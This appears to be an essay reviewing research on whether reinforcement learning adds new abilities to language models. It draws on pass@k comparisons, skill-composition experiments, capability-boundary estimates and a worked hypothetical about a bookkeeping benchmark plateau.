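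Better tools can help where more attempts can't. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. The model has to search for the director's name and then for the nationality. With only one search per attempt, it can try a thousand times and still fail, unless it remembers the answer. They therefore vary both the number of attempts and the number of searches within each one.

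### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the trained model's score on one attempt could approach what the base model achieves over many attempts, but would then flatten until somebody built a better base model. If reinforcement learning can add abilities, this limit does not apply.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the case for a ceiling in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128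 attempts. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in agents, where many people had expected post-training to be indispensable. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved only 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share that the model never solved from 12% to 44%. The main comparison was run with the post-trained models' step-by-step thinking switched off, which probably made them look weaker than they are in normal use.

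Some of the reported crossovers may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models trained by reinforcement learning. Only one met a strict statistical standard for being ahead of its base model at few attempts and behind it at many. It did so narrowly, and no model met the standard after a correction for testing nine models. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its answers, and its trained version did on 12%.

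On a cleaner set of 1,060 contest problems with a much higher limit, Yang confirmed small crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion parameters and found none for two with 7 billion. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, though, training helped with hard problems.

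Other researchers object to pass@k itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts. But lucky answers don't seem to explain everything Yue and colleagues saw. They read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems.

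#### Combining skills the model already has

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has practised. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate rules for transforming strings of characters, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one rule to the output of another, in combinations it had not seen. This ability carried over to longer chains of rules and to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew. In a post about this work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well when given many attempts, which leaves little to add.

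*OMEGA* (2025) contradicts this less than it seems to, because its training left out problems that combined skills. Its models often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills after training on each, yet mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues also found that practising the separate skills wasn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly, since it did train on combined problems. Reinforcement learning extended chains from two steps to between three and five, but achieved nothing if the model had seen no combined examples beforehand.

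Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a convincing way to reconcile these results. Qu's task has two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The table shows how often three small models solved problems that mix the operations in one attempt, before and after the same reinforcement learning:

| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
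|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the second row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own but never solved a mixed problem on the test. Only Gemma learned to solve them. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it enough to start learning from. The other two models had no successes to reinforce until they saw some examples.

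So a skill can look absent at 64 attempts, fail to improve at all with reinforcement learning, and still be learnable from only a hundred examples. This makes it hard to infer a true limit from failed training. It also undermines a decision reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on post-training. The team cancelled a longer training run because its base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19. Cancelling was a reasonable way to save money on that method, and the team accepts that a different method might have worked.

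Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried a different method on real mathematics problems. They found the problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle twice. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

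Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the new training turned 226 into successes. Total failures fell only to 350, so 38 other cases must have changed from success to failure. Some changes in both directions are probably luck. One of the models, built for long reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, a score low enough to suggest that something was cutting its answers short.

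The evidence from agents is weaker. Zhai and colleagues report that training expanded what an agent could do on questions that require a series of searches. Out of 100 questions, the agent became able to answer five and lost the ability to answer one. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three, so the net gain of four on the search questions could easily be chance.

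Reinforcement learning seems able to teach a model to combine its existing skills in new ways, provided the model occasionally succeeds or someone shows it how. It does little when every attempt fails. These experiments used models with at most 35 billion parameters, and most had far fewer, so frontier models may behave differently. Even where training only makes a skill more reliable, the improvement can be enough to make a previously useless skill useful.

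### Larger models and better methods

Enlarging the base model is a less precise test, because it tends to improve everything somewhat. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared it with a change that takes less compute. They first trained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They then trained a model four times as large on the same text, and another of the original size on that text plus 10 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning.

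The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics, but reinforcement learning improved its score no more than the original's. Reinforcement learning added much more when the model had been given the extra text. A lack of relevant material therefore partly held back training for these small models, as the weak-skill explanation predicts. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model also raised scores at both one and 32 attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues described appeared only if the model had first learned to imitate written solutions.

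To see what newer methods achieve with the same computing power, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimate a capability boundary for each benchmark, which is roughly the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation exceed. Using the 98th percentile instead of the record keeps a few freak results from setting the boundary. They assume an S-shaped curve:

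attainable score = floor + range / (1 + e^(−(a + b × z)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining computation, and b can't be negative, so more computation never lowers the attainable score. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of models remain above. The test then fits the curve to models from one period and compares it with models from the next. If clearly more than 2% of the later models exceed the curve, the boundary has moved.

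The boundary, set so that 98% of models would fall under it, hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025 on four benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR (a set of long reasoning puzzles). On these, the share of newer models under the old boundary stayed within two points of 98%. The boundary rose on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and slightly, in the earliest comparison, on a test of following instructions. Models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed under the old boundaries, except in mathematics, where the gains came mainly at high levels of computation.

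A second analysis holds model size fixed. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with a stable boundary, because newer models of the same size can train on much more text and so use more computation.

The mathematics result is strong evidence against a true limit on these problems for models of that size. The stable boundaries are harder to interpret. Small models may lack room for the facts needed for MMLU-Pro, which would be a real limit for them but not for language models in general. Alternatively, developers may have put their effort into mathematics. The estimates also count only pretraining compute, so gains from a long run of reinforcement learning look like gains from a better method that used no extra compute. They come mostly from openly available models,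 so models from a few developers with an unusual method could score well above the curve.

### How much a single run hides

Most published scores come from one model making one attempt at each task. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks therefore miss 82% of model performance. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks to find how well someone could do by always picking the best result.

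The 82% is a reduction in errors, and it assumes a judge that recognizes every correct answer and costs nothing. A task counts as solved if any of the 210 attempts succeeded. The average score rises 12.8 points, from 82.4% for the best single model to 95.2%, so average errors fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a cut of 73%. The 82% comes from calculating the percentage cut on each benchmark and then averaging those cuts, so going from 97.4% to 100% on an easy programming test counts as a 100% cut in errors.

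Most of the gain also comes from combining different models rather than from repeated runs. With one attempt per model, the same perfect judge already cuts errors by 66%, because different models fail on different tasks. On GPQA Diamond, this gives a perfect score. But each question has four options, so 21 models guessing independently would include the right one 99.8% of the time, which makes the perfect score almost meaningless.

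The average cost also rises from $0.17 for the best single model to $9.34 for all 210 attempts, 55 times as much, though a system that stopped at the first correct answer would cost less. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line, the best single model scored 40.8%. At least one model succeeded on 57.4% of tasks when each model had one attempt, and on 74.2% when each had ten. Guessing helps little on these tasks, so models available at the time could do many more of them than the best score suggested. If scores had flattened at 41%, a true limit would have been a poor explanation for much of the remaining 59%.

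### One plateau from first check to verdict

Suppose three successive frontier models score 78%, 79% and 79% over a year on a test of 500 bookkeeping tasks. Reviewers find that 30 of the tasks have wrong answer keys, and no model passes any of them. Without those tasks, the scores are 83%, 84% and 84%, so the faulty tasks lowered the scores but didn't cause them to flatten.

The reviewers then sort the remaining 470 tasks and find that 80 involve contradictory records. The oldest and newest models each solve 20 of these 80, or 25%. On the other 390 tasks they score 95% and 96%. In real bookkeeping, 40% of the work involves contradictory records. Reweighted to match that share, the scores are 67% and 68%. The test overstated the models' usefulness, but its mix of tasks didn't cause the plateau, because the reweighted curve is also flat.

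Next, the newest model gets 64 attempts at each of the 60 contradictory-record tasks it failed. It solves 36 at least once, and accountants confirm that the reasoning is sound, so on those tasks the skill is present but unreliable. For the other 24, the testers use Qu's proposed method of supplying the first part of a correct solution. The model now finishes 18 of them, so it can evidently carry out the later steps but doesn't reach them on its own. The other six failures remain unexplained.

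The developer then trains the model on 2,000 new tasks with contradictory records, including some worked examples. Success on the test's 80 tasks rises from 25% to 85%, though part of that gain probably came from learning the style of the test. After the training, other accountants write 200 fresh tasks for different software. The original model scores 25% on these and the trained model scores 61%. That 36-point gain is much too large to be chance, so 25% was not a true limit.

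The newest base model might have made this training possible, so the developer gives last year's base model the same training. It reaches 55% on the fresh tasks, which means most of the improvement was available a year earlier and the plateau came mainly from the developer's neglect of the skill. With the hard tasks at 61%, the score reweighted to real bookkeeping rises from 68% to 82%. If last year's model had stayed near 25%, the better explanation would have been that the skill needed a stronger base model, and a forecaster would have had to watch pretraining as well.

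### What these tests can't settle

Outsiders can run only some of these tests on the leading closed models. They can repair a benchmark, reweight it, and pay for more attempts. They usually can't obtain the base model or choose how the developer trains it, so they can't compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. They have to rely on the developer's account or experiment on open models. Developers have little reason to publish failed attempts to train a skill, and open models may lack skills that the closed ones have.

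Success after targeted training can also be misleading, because the model may have memorized answers or learned the habits of the people who wrote the tasks. New items from other writers reduce this problem, but they can't remove it if everyone draws on the same textbooks. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose much faster than scores on a private set of similar games, so even a real gain can be narrower than it looks.

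A model's failure after training does not prove a limit, because the training may have used too few examples, a bad grader or tasks that were too hard to begin with, as Qu's experiment demonstrated. Tests of the component skills can also mislead. Some of Qu's models scored about zero on one operation by itself, yet used it correctly inside longer solutions.

The case for a true limit can still gain support if getting past it would take far more training. Suppose success on a skill is 25% and each tenfold increase in training adds 5 points. Reaching 75% would take ten such increases, or ten billion times as much training. If several methods improved this slowly, developers would have good reason to stop until somebody found a better one.
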